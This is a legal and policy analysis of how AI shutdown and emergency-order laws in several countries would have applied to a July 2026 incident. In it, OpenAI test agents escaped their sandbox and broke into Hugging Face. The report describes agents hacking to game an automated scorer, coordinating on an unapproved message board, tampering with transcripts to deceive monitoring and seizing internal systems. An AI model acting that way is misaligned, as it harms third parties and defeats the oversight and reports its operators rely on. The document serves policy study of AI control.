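On September 3, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced a bill that would permanently ban companies from developing or deploying "superintelligence". According to their summary, quoted in WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, the ban covers systems that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities" or that could dominate humans, for example by overthrowing the US government. The title of their announcement also mentions a temporary pause in advanced AI development.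 They had not introduced the bill by mid-September.

| | S. 5616 (2024) | Hawley–Blumenthal bill (2025) | Sanders–Casar plan (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Under Secretary of Commerce | Nobody judges the model; the Energy Secretary decides what developers must supply | Not reported |
| What it bars | Releasing a model that the Under Secretary has prohibited | Releasing a model without taking part in federal testing | Developing or deploying superintelligence |
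| Penalty for going ahead | Up to 10 years in prison; up to $1 million a day for breaking the rules | At least $1 million a day | Not reported |

Of the three, only a ban on development could stop a training run, but which runs it covers depends on the definition. Today's models already outperform most people on many written tests and still fail at tasks that people find easy. If "match or exceed" applied to any broad set of tasks, the ban might cover models that are already on sale. If it applied to everything people can do, a developer could plausibly deny that its next model would qualify until training was finished.

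Hawley and Blumenthal's bill contains a narrower definition of superintelligence, for use in research. A system qualifies only if it works autonomously for long stretches, matches people across most tasks, and could modify itself in ways that escape human control. A court could apply this definition more predictably, but a company whose system meets the first two conditions might dispute the third for years.

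Reviewing a model before release has a major practical advantage over an emergency order because nobody depends on the model yet. A refusal doesn't cut off any hospital or business, and the developer can't argue that officials are destroying an existing service. Delay also hurts the developer rather than the government, so the developer has a reason to hand over evidence quickly. For open-weight models, only a refusal before release can work fully. However, every covered model has to go through the process, including the harmless ones, and a slow office could hold back a whole industry. A developer could also keep a dangerous model and use it in-house, since the bans in both Senate bills cover only releases outside the company.

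### Britain: switching off the data centre

Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed adding a shutdown power to the UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the rules protecting essential services from cyberattacks. Seven other Labour MPs, two Conservatives, a Plaid Cymru MP and an independent backed his new clause, according to the UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026).

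The clause allowed for regulations that would let the Secretary of State "direct the shutdown" of data centres, or of AI systems that a data centre used or deployed, in an "AI security or operational emergency". The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe three things:

- a relevant network or information system had suffered a security or operational compromise
- the AI system had caused the compromise or contributed to it
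- the compromise posed a catastrophic risk, such as large-scale disruption to essential services or severe, large-scale harm to human life

Like China's Cybersecurity Law, this trigger doesn't cover dangers that leave networks intact, such as help with making a pathogen. The clause also provided only that regulations "may" create the power, so a government that disliked the idea could have chosen not to make them.

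The clause would have required more preparation than the AI Kill Switch Act, which does not require drills. Operators of data centres used to train or run AI systems would have had to install the equipment needed to obey a shutdown direction, keep secure communication channels for the minister, and hold regular emergency exercises. After a shutdown, a data centre could not reopen until its operator had reported on the incident and taken steps to prevent a recurrence. The minister would have had to report to Parliament within seven days and try to arrange a debate in each House.

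Breaking the rules on equipment and exercises would have been a criminal offence. If the minister reasonably believed that an operator was committing or about to commit that offence, the regulations could have let officials close premises, turn systems off themselves and take any other action needed to control the risk. The clause gave operators in this situation a right to apply to the High Court, which could have confirmed, changed or cancelled the requirements, added new ones or ordered compensation.

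The High Court application in the clause covered only the officials' direct action, not the original shutdown direction, so an operator that received only a direction would have had to rely on ordinary judicial review. In judicial review, courts check whether a minister acted lawfully and rationally but don't usually award compensation for a mistake. The clause also didn't expressly make it an offence to ignore a direction, although the regulations could have included a duty to obey.

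The House of Commons debated the new clause on June 16, along with dozens of other amendments, according to Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). The Bill then went to the House of Lords without it. By late August, three peers, Lord Clement-Jones, Baroness Kidron and Baroness Harding, had tabled a revised version, according to UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026). The revised version also covers "AI providers", companies that deploy AI on a substantial scale in Britain. They would need their own shutdown equipment and drills. The maximum penalty for breaking these rules would be two years in prison.

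The revision also fixed a gap in the Commons version, which required the emergency to involve an AI system available to many people in Britain or to essential services. An agent that escaped from a company's internal test, as OpenAI's did in July, might not have counted. The peers' definition includes any AI system "operating from data centres", so the minister could respond to an unreleased model, though only by shutting down the whole data centre. But the peers made the new penalty subsection (6), which used to contain the officials' powers to act, without updating the reference to that subsection in the passage on notice and the High Court.

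By the time of the UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to Be Moved in Grand Committee* (2026), peers were due to resume at clause 37, so they had already passed the point after clause 29 where the shutdown clause would have gone. A Grand Committee can amend a bill only if nobody present objects, so it could not have added the clause over the government's opposition. There was no sign by early December that Parliament had adopted the clause, though peers can usually propose an amendment again at a later stage.

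An order to a data centre would be most useful when the developer can't or won't help, for example because it has lost control of its model, or because it is based abroad and ignores British officials. The data centre's operators can still cut the power in those cases. The British clause would have let the government order them to do so, while California's SB 1047 did not include that power in its rules on computing clusters.

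The shutdown power would work only on machines in Britain. Sobel said in the Commons debate that having data centres in the UK allows the government to regulate them, which implies that it can't regulate those elsewhere. A developer could send British users' requests to servers in Ireland or Virginia within minutes. The Lords version partly addresses this by covering AI providers, who control where the requests go, but the minister would then again depend on the developer's cooperation.

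A data centre also serves many customers. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, told the House that Amazon and Microsoft hold 70–80% of the UK's public cloud market. Shutting down one of their data centres to stop one model could interrupt banks, shops and government departments that had nothing to do with it. The clause let the minister target a single AI system instead, but a cloud operator that rents out machines may not know which ones run the model. Drills would help the operator find out in advance, so they are worth requiring even if no minister ever gives the order.

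Peers proposed two other powers that would avoid most of this collateral damage. Lord Clement-Jones's clause would let the government's AI Security Institute set safety standards for certain frontier systems, inspect those systems and require a company to suspend or restrict any that fell short. It would apply where a system's capabilities posed a material risk to the networks behind essential activities, even without an emergency. Baroness Kidron's clause would require companies to get the institute's approval before offering certain AI products in Britain. A company would have to show that its product was "not capable" of crossing listed red lines, which include evading shutdown and supporting the development of biological weapons. No test can prove that a general-purpose model will never do something, so the institute would have to refuse nearly every frontier model or interpret "not capable"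 loosely.

The Bill already lets a minister give national-security directions to the organisations it regulates, which include large data centres. TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 43* (2026) records the February committee debate, in which the Liberal Democrat MP David Chadwick moved to add a requirement "to remove, disable or modify hardware, software or other facilities" to the existing list, which suggests he doubted that the list went that far. In a real emergency, a minister would probably try to use clause 43 anyway, but operators would have had no equipment or drills to prepare them for the order.

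## One incident under each law: what the authorities could have ordered

The table answers the seven questions for the main laws and bills. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, but the table includes it because no American law since has given a judge as much power over a model.

| Law or bill | Who orders | Trigger | Possible orders | Stages within reach | Speed | Challenge | Cost of disobedience |
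|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, powers over models | European Commission | Necessity; mitigation also needs serious concern after an evaluation | Mitigation, restriction, withdrawal, recall | Supply in the EU, perhaps some internal use | About two weeks' notice, less if urgent | EU General Court; order normally stays in force | Fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover |
| China's Cybersecurity Law and AI rules | Internet regulator, police and other departments | Breach of the rules, or a security risk | Correction, suspension, closure | Public services; research only if networks are in danger | Same day in serious cases | Review or lawsuit; order normally stays in force | Up to RMB 10 million; closure |
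| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Science minister | Confirmed breach | Ending or correcting the breach | Whatever the broken duty covers | After an investigation | Administrative appeal or lawsuit | Up to KRW 30 million, on hold for now |
| US export law | Commerce Secretary | Risk from foreign access | Licence requirement | Transfers of weights, foreign staff, hosted use (disputed) | Same day | Internal appeal; narrow court claims | Up to $1 million and 20 years in prison |
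| California SB 53, New York RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315 | Nobody under these laws, perhaps a judge under others | Breach of a reporting duty or of the developer's own framework | None, only penalties | Whatever the framework covers | Pace of a lawsuit | Defence in court | $1 million per violation; up to $3 million for repeats in New York and Illinois |
| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | A judge, if the Attorney General sued | Violation of the bill | Any suitable injunction | All stages, on copies the developer controls | A day or two | Hearing within about three weeks; appeal | Contempt of court |
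| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Homeland Security Secretary | An incident outside structured testing | Restriction, suspension, shutdown | Models on sale, including staff use | Immediate, no expiry | Reconsideration within days; D.C. Circuit | Up to $20 million a day |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Commerce Secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk | Suspension, restriction | Training, internal use, release | Immediate; lapses after 45 days, or 90 for a final order | Agency hearing; court only after a final order | Up to $10 million a day and 10 years in prison |

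### The July attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into computer systems. It ran them as agents, which use software tools and work through long tasks without a person directing each step. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. The test environment was supposed to keep the agents off the open internet.

According to OpenAI's August technical report, agents reached the internet on July 8. Between July 11 and 13 they broke into parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. They took credentials, some internal data and four private code repositories.

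The incident involved two models. GPT-5.6 Sol is a commercial product, though the agents in the test ran without the filters that customers get. A research model of similar size did most of the hacking. Only a few OpenAI employees used that model, and the company never intended to release it.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, sent researchers to OpenAI to study the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board OpenAI hadn't approved. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had unsolvable exercises, and METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it.

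Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on July 16. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. On July 20 OpenAI found evidence that its agents were probably responsible, and on July 21 it told the public.

OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. A monitoring tool flagged unusual activity by test agents on June 27, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. On July 5 responders found that agents had taken over an internal software service. They shut it down and restarted the cyber tests two days later. On July 19, after the attack on Hugging Face had ended, agents running a different unreleased model gained control of parts of OpenAI's research systems. An order on July 21 would therefore have dealt with a continuing problem.

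### Three dates

This comparison counts July 21 as the first day. It assumes that the bills and SB 1047 were law with all their rules in place, and that the Chinese and Korean rules applied to a similar developer based in each country. EU law and California's SB 53 apply from their actual dates.

| | First day (July 21) | After a month (August 21) | After three months (October 21) |
|---|---|---|---|
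| EU AI Act | Nothing | Information request, evaluation, perhaps interim measures | Mitigation, if an evaluation had raised serious concern |
| China | Order to remove the danger to networks; interview | Fine | Delay in filing the developer's next model |
| South Korea | Investigation | Corrective order, if officials had confirmed a breach | Fine for ignoring it, in theory |
| US export law | Licence requirement for foreign access | The same, until Commerce lifted it | The same |
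| California SB 53 | Nothing | Nothing, though a report might be overdue | Lawsuit for a penalty |
| SB 1047 | Request to a judge for a temporary order | Injunction, possibly including a halt to training | The same, plus a claim for penalties |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Shutdown of GPT-5.6 Sol; doubtful for the research model | Order still in force | Order still in force unless the Secretary or a court had ended it |
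| FRONTIER Act | Provisional halt to training and internal use | Provisional order still in force, hearing under way | Final order, if the Secretary had made a full finding |

Several laws are missing or nearly empty here, for different reasons:

- **The model was unreleased.** China's Interim Measures on generative AI exclude research that doesn't serve the public. The US Senate bills from 2024 and 2025 regulate releases, so they wouldn't have covered a model that OpenAI planned to keep.
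- **It happened in a test.** The EU AI Act excludes testing before a model comes to market, and the AI Kill Switch Act excludes incidents in structured testing. Lawyers can argue about both.
- **Nobody was hurt.** Under SB 53, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. The British proposal on data centres requires a catastrophic risk, and could reach only machines in Britain.

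### Brussels and the test exclusion

The European Commission had no enforcement powers over model developers until August 2, but it did know about the attack. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* quotes an official saying that OpenAI and Anthropic had both told the Commission about their incidents before the public heard of them. Anthropic had found that its Claude models broke into three organisations during tests.

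By mid-October the AI Office was investigating both companies, as Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported. According to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, the Commission considered the companies' voluntary answers insufficient and asked about security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of model use. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates requests on the same subjects to late August, so the October reports may describe those requests. The Commission had not announced a breach.

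*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act applies at all. A Commission official's answer, reported in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, is that the Office won't enforce the rules during testing, but that they apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

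This reading of the exclusion is reasonable, because breaking into another company's servers isn't research or testing in any ordinary sense. But the duties to assess and reduce systemic risk fall on companies that have placed a model on the market, and a model that escapes from a test hasn't been supplied to anyone. OpenAI could therefore concede that the exclusion no longer protected it after July 8 and still deny that it owed any duties for the research model.

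The Commission has a better case over GPT-5.6 Sol. The exclusion covers only testing done before a model comes to market, so if OpenAI was already selling Sol in the EU, its duties for Sol also applied during the test. OpenAI could object that the attack happened before August 2, but the duties had applied for a year by then. The Commission could also avoid this argument by looking at how OpenAI tests Sol now.

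Even so, the available measures don't fit the danger very well. Withdrawing Sol from the European market would punish customers for something their version probably wouldn't have done. OpenAI says the safeguards in its commercial service would have detected the activity as unsafe. The useful measure would be a request that OpenAI isolate and monitor its test agents better, but the Commission would first have to evaluate the model, and three months would be a short time for that.

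The Commission also depends on people telling it what happens inside a laboratory. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes a tool that lets employees and contractors of model developers report anonymously to the AI Office. An insider who disagreed with the decision to keep the tests running could have used it two weeks before the attack, although the Commission did not yet have enforcement powers.

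### American laws on the books, and the one California vetoed

The US Commerce Department could have sent OpenAI a letter like the one it sent Anthropic in June over a bypassed filter. OpenAI might then have had to bar foreign employees from the research model and cut off foreign users of GPT-5.6 Sol, or all users if it couldn't tell which were foreign. No such letter to OpenAI is public. This law would have been of almost no use in the July incident, when hundreds of agents broke into a company, because American staff could have gone on running the same tests.

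California's SB 53 might not have required a report. OpenAI could argue that nobody was hurt, and the Attorney General's best answer would be that some agents deceived the company's monitoring. METR found that they had tampered with about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, so that the record showed a different command from the one the agent ran. SB 53 excludes deception in a test designed to provoke it, but this test was designed to measure hacking. The deception must also materially increase the risk of a catastrophe, which is harder to show because METR describes all the tampering it saw as small in scale. If the duty applied, OpenAI had 15 days from its discovery to report, until about August 4.

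The Attorney General could also compare OpenAI's conduct, most obviously the decision of June 27, with the company's published safety framework, which must cover internal use and incident response. Any penalty would come months later and would not change the models.

SB 1047 would have given the state much more power to act. OpenAI would probably have had to report within 72 hours, because the bill covered models acting on their own if this demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm. The Attorney General could have asked a judge for a temporary order by July 23. The state would still have needed a violation, such as a safety protocol that OpenAI hadn't followed or a lack of reasonable care in the tests. The bill allowed "reasonable evaluation" of dangerous models, but a judge might well have doubted that restarting the tests two days after agents had taken over an internal system was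 reasonable. The theft of the code repositories would probably also have satisfied the bill's condition for a civil penalty.

### Does the AI Kill Switch Act cover its sponsors' own example?

Representatives Lieu and Moran used the attack to promote their bill from the start. On August 6, Lieu said on television that advanced models were "already doing, as you noted, unauthorized hacks of other companies" (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026).

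But under the bill, an event counts as an incident only if it occurs "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and the breach began during a test. Broadband Breakfast also points out that OpenAI had not released one of the models.

OpenAI would argue that every agent in the attack was taking a test at the time, so the whole episode happened during structured testing. The Secretary of Homeland Security would argue that the test consisted of exercises in OpenAI's own environment, which did not include Hugging Face's servers. The bill's definition of red-teaming helps the Secretary a little because it requires a "controlled environment". But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could say that its test was of this other kind and didn't need a controlled environment.

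The Secretary has the better argument about the break-in. The exclusion exists so that developers can safely provoke bad behaviour and correct it, and that reason does not apply when the target is a company that never agreed to the test. By the same reasoning, the agents' message board and transcript tampering would stay excluded, because they happened on OpenAI's systems during the test. OpenAI might also argue that the agents were only trying to pass the test, which was the goal it had given them, but this defence would be weak because METR found that some agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their task.

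The bigger obstacle is that the research model was unreleased. The bill applies to companies that offer a system to others, and it is unclear whether an order can also cover a system that such a company has not released. An order would be on safer legal ground against GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells. But the research model drove the attack, and the Secretary would have to explain why shutting down a product with working safeguards was proportionate. The testing exclusion alone probably doesn't put the sponsors' example outside the bill, but together with the focus on commercial models it leaves the Secretary with clear power only over GPT-5.6 Sol, the less important model in the attack.

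The doubt would also delay the first report. A company must report within 15 days only if it has had a covered incident, and OpenAI's lawyers could advise in good faith that OpenAI hadn't had one. Congress could fix both problems by ending the exclusion when a model acts on systems whose owners haven't agreed to the test, and by letting an order cover any large model a covered company operates.

If the order had been valid, OpenAI could have asked for reconsideration until July 23, with an answer due by July 28, and could have challenged the order in the D.C. Circuit until September 19. It would also have had to preserve the models' weights and records. METR could study the attack because OpenAI chose to share about 1,300 transcripts, but OpenAI set the dates METR examined and excluded its own response from the investigation. Homeland Security could have demanded records of the whole episode,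 including OpenAI's response.

Moran now co-chairs a new House caucus on AI safety. Lau and colleagues describe it as a rapid-response body that will assess the causes of AI failures. The caucus can inform Congress quickly after the next attack, but it can't order a company to do anything.

### A FRONTIER Act order served on July 21

The FRONTIER Act has neither of these gaps. It covers internal use and development, and its power to issue emergency orders has no exception for tests. Its duty to report incidents covers any loss of control, harmful or not, so OpenAI would have had to tell Commerce by July 23.

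The difficulty is that the attack came nowhere near the bill's threshold for a catastrophic risk, which is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in property damage. Hardwareluxx reports that Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions by the agents and found its customers' other models and datasets untouched.

The Secretary of Commerce, however, would be judging what the models might do next. Within 13 hours, the agents had gone from running code on one Hugging Face server to administrative control of several groups of machines. Agents that can do this to a technology company might do it to a hospital network or a power supplier, and OpenAI called the episode a critical shift in the security landscape. OpenAI would reply that the agents were trying to pass a test and showed no sign of targeting hospitals. The Secretary needs only a preliminary determination to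 issue a provisional order, and no court could have reviewed one on ordinary grounds until a final order followed, so an order on July 21 would probably have stood.

OpenAI would have had until July 31 to ask for a hearing. The Secretary's decision would then have been due by August 30, and the provisional order would have lapsed by September 4. METR published its findings on August 26, four days before the decision deadline. Without them, the Secretary would have relied mostly on OpenAI's own account, since the bill doesn't let Commerce subpoena documents. A final order issued on September 4 would have lasted until December 3 unless renewed.

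That order would have been harder to justify than the provisional one. By September, OpenAI had stopped the test, rebuilt the affected systems and halted work on the research model. It could have argued that a model nobody runs poses no imminent risk. But the bill requires the Secretary to lift an order only if the activity would be safe once the order ended, so the decision would have depended on what OpenAI planned to do with the model. A promise not to restart it might have been enough.

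The Secretary would also have had to name the right models. The agents that took over OpenAI's research systems on July 19 ran on a different model from the two involved at Hugging Face. An order naming only those two would have covered only them and models derived from them, so it might not have covered the model used on July 19.

### Stopping the training

OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work with the research model's family by July 23 and had locked down the weights. On July 25 it stopped all training and use of the model and of models derived from it. On July 29 it shut down one more version that it had overlooked.

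Only the FRONTIER Act would have expressly empowered an official to order that halt. An order on July 21 would have brought it forward by at most four days. It would have made more difference to the restart. OpenAI decides case by case when its teams may use these models again, under restrictions it wrote itself. Under an order, it would have had to meet the Secretary's published conditions or wait for the order to lapse.

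SB 1047 would have let a judge stop the training if the state proved a violation, though the judge might have seen no urgency after learning that OpenAI had already stopped. Chinese officials could have ordered a developer to disconnect agents that were attacking other networks, and could probably have obtained a pause in training informally. The state laws could penalise a developer that had promised a pause in its framework and then continued training. The AI Kill Switch Act doesn't mention training, and neither the European Commission nor South Korea's minister has a clear power over it.

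Some new proposals would leave the same gap. Lau and colleagues report that Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants the government to be able to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. That power would not have applied to the dangerous model in July, because it wasn't deployed.

### If OpenAI had published the weights

If OpenAI had published the research model's weights in June, it could still have stopped its own training and turned off its own copies on July 25, but thousands of other people might have had a copy by then. In reality, OpenAI took both of those steps, moved the weights into restricted storage and removed other copies from its research systems. This worked because it held all the copies.

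No law in the table would have solved this. A withdrawal would have closed OpenAI's download page, and a shutdown would have stopped the model on machines that OpenAI owned or rented. Anyone else with a copy could have kept running it. A daily penalty wouldn't have helped, because the copies would still have existed after OpenAI had fully obeyed the order. The same would be true if a thief, or an agent, had copied the weights without permission.

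The safeguards would also have been a problem, because someone with a copy of the weights can run the model without filters for as long as they like. In July the agents ran without the filters that customers get, but OpenAI restored control by ending the test.

A recall could still have done something. It can count as a recall under the EU AI Act even if copies remain, so OpenAI could have complied by closing its own download page and taking further steps such as these:

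- asking other platforms to remove the weights, among them Hugging Face itself
- telling cloud companies that sell access to the model to stop
- ending the licence, where its terms allow that, so that law-abiding companies have a reason to switch
- giving security teams the technical signs of an attack by the model and a list of the flaws it is known to exploit

Cloud companies are probably the most useful target. METR writes that OpenAI's tests launched tens of thousands of agents, and a model of this size needs expensive hardware to run even a few. A small group with a downloaded copy would have to rent machines to attack on the same scale. The British clause would have let a minister order data centres in Britain to stop running the model. The AI Kill Switch Act could reach a cloud company that earned at least $500 million a year from the model, which would exclude most cloud companies.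 Under the FRONTIER Act, an order binds outsiders only if they know of it and act together with the developer. Chinese regulators could suspend each public chatbot built on the weights, one company at a time.

These measures would reduce the number of people using the model but would not stop a determined criminal with enough hardware. An order about published weights therefore matters most before the release. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary forbid a release if the risk was imminent. SB 1047 would have banned a release if the risk was unreasonable, and the 2024 Senate bill would have let an official prohibit one after a review. The Commission's guidelines treat a download as placing a model on the market, so its clearest powers would begin at release, when they would be least useful.

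### Penalties at $40 billion a year

In August 2026, The Business Times reported in *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO* that OpenAI's annualised revenue, its recent revenue projected over a full year, had passed $40 billion, or about $110 million a day. The table uses this figure for every law, including those that wouldn't have applied to OpenAI.

| Highest penalty | Amount | Compared with revenue |
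|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act, defying an order | $20 million a day | 18% of each day's revenue |
| FRONTIER Act, defying an order | $10 million a day | 9% of each day's revenue |
| EU AI Act, ignoring a requested measure | $1.2 billion, once | 11 days |
| New York and Illinois, repeat violation | $3 million | 39 minutes |
| China's Cybersecurity Law | About $1.5 million | 20 minutes |
| California SB 53 | $1 million | 13 minutes |
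| South Korea, ignoring a corrective order | About $20,000 | 16 seconds |

The EU's fine is the largest single sum, and a company would have to defy an AI Kill Switch Act order for 60 days to owe as much. But the Commission can impose the fine only after sending its findings and hearing the company, while a daily penalty starts accruing immediately. The bills' fixed amounts would deter companies less as they grow, whereas the EU's 3% fine would rise with turnover. For a company with $70 billion in annual revenue, $20 million would be about 10% of one day's revenue.

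Total revenue is a rough guide to whether a penalty will work, because a developer compares the penalty with what it would lose by obeying. The research model had no customers, so OpenAI lost some research time but no sales by turning it off, and even a modest daily penalty would probably have been enough to make it comply. If GPT-5.6 Sol brought in half of OpenAI's revenue, or about $55 million a day, paying a penalty of $20 million a day would be cheaper than turning it off, though contempt of court or the threat of prison might still deter executives from refusing.

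For a commercial model, the order itself is usually a heavier burden than a fine. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam, quoted by Help Net Security, expects corrective orders under the AI Act to outnumber major fines in the first year. He thinks that having to stop using a system until it complies could hurt more than a one-time penalty.

Mistakes could also lead to large penalties under the bills. If an order on July 21 had required OpenAI to stop the whole family of research models at once, OpenAI would have been in breach for eight days, because it overlooked one version until July 29. The maximum penalty would have been $160 million under the AI Kill Switch Act, assuming the order could cover unreleased models, and $80 million under the FRONTIER Act. The AI Kill Switch Act excuses technical defects that a company corrects within 30 days of discovering them, and OpenAI would have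 tried to rely on that. The FRONTIER Act's section on emergency orders has no such clause, so OpenAI would have had to persuade a judge to set a lower amount.
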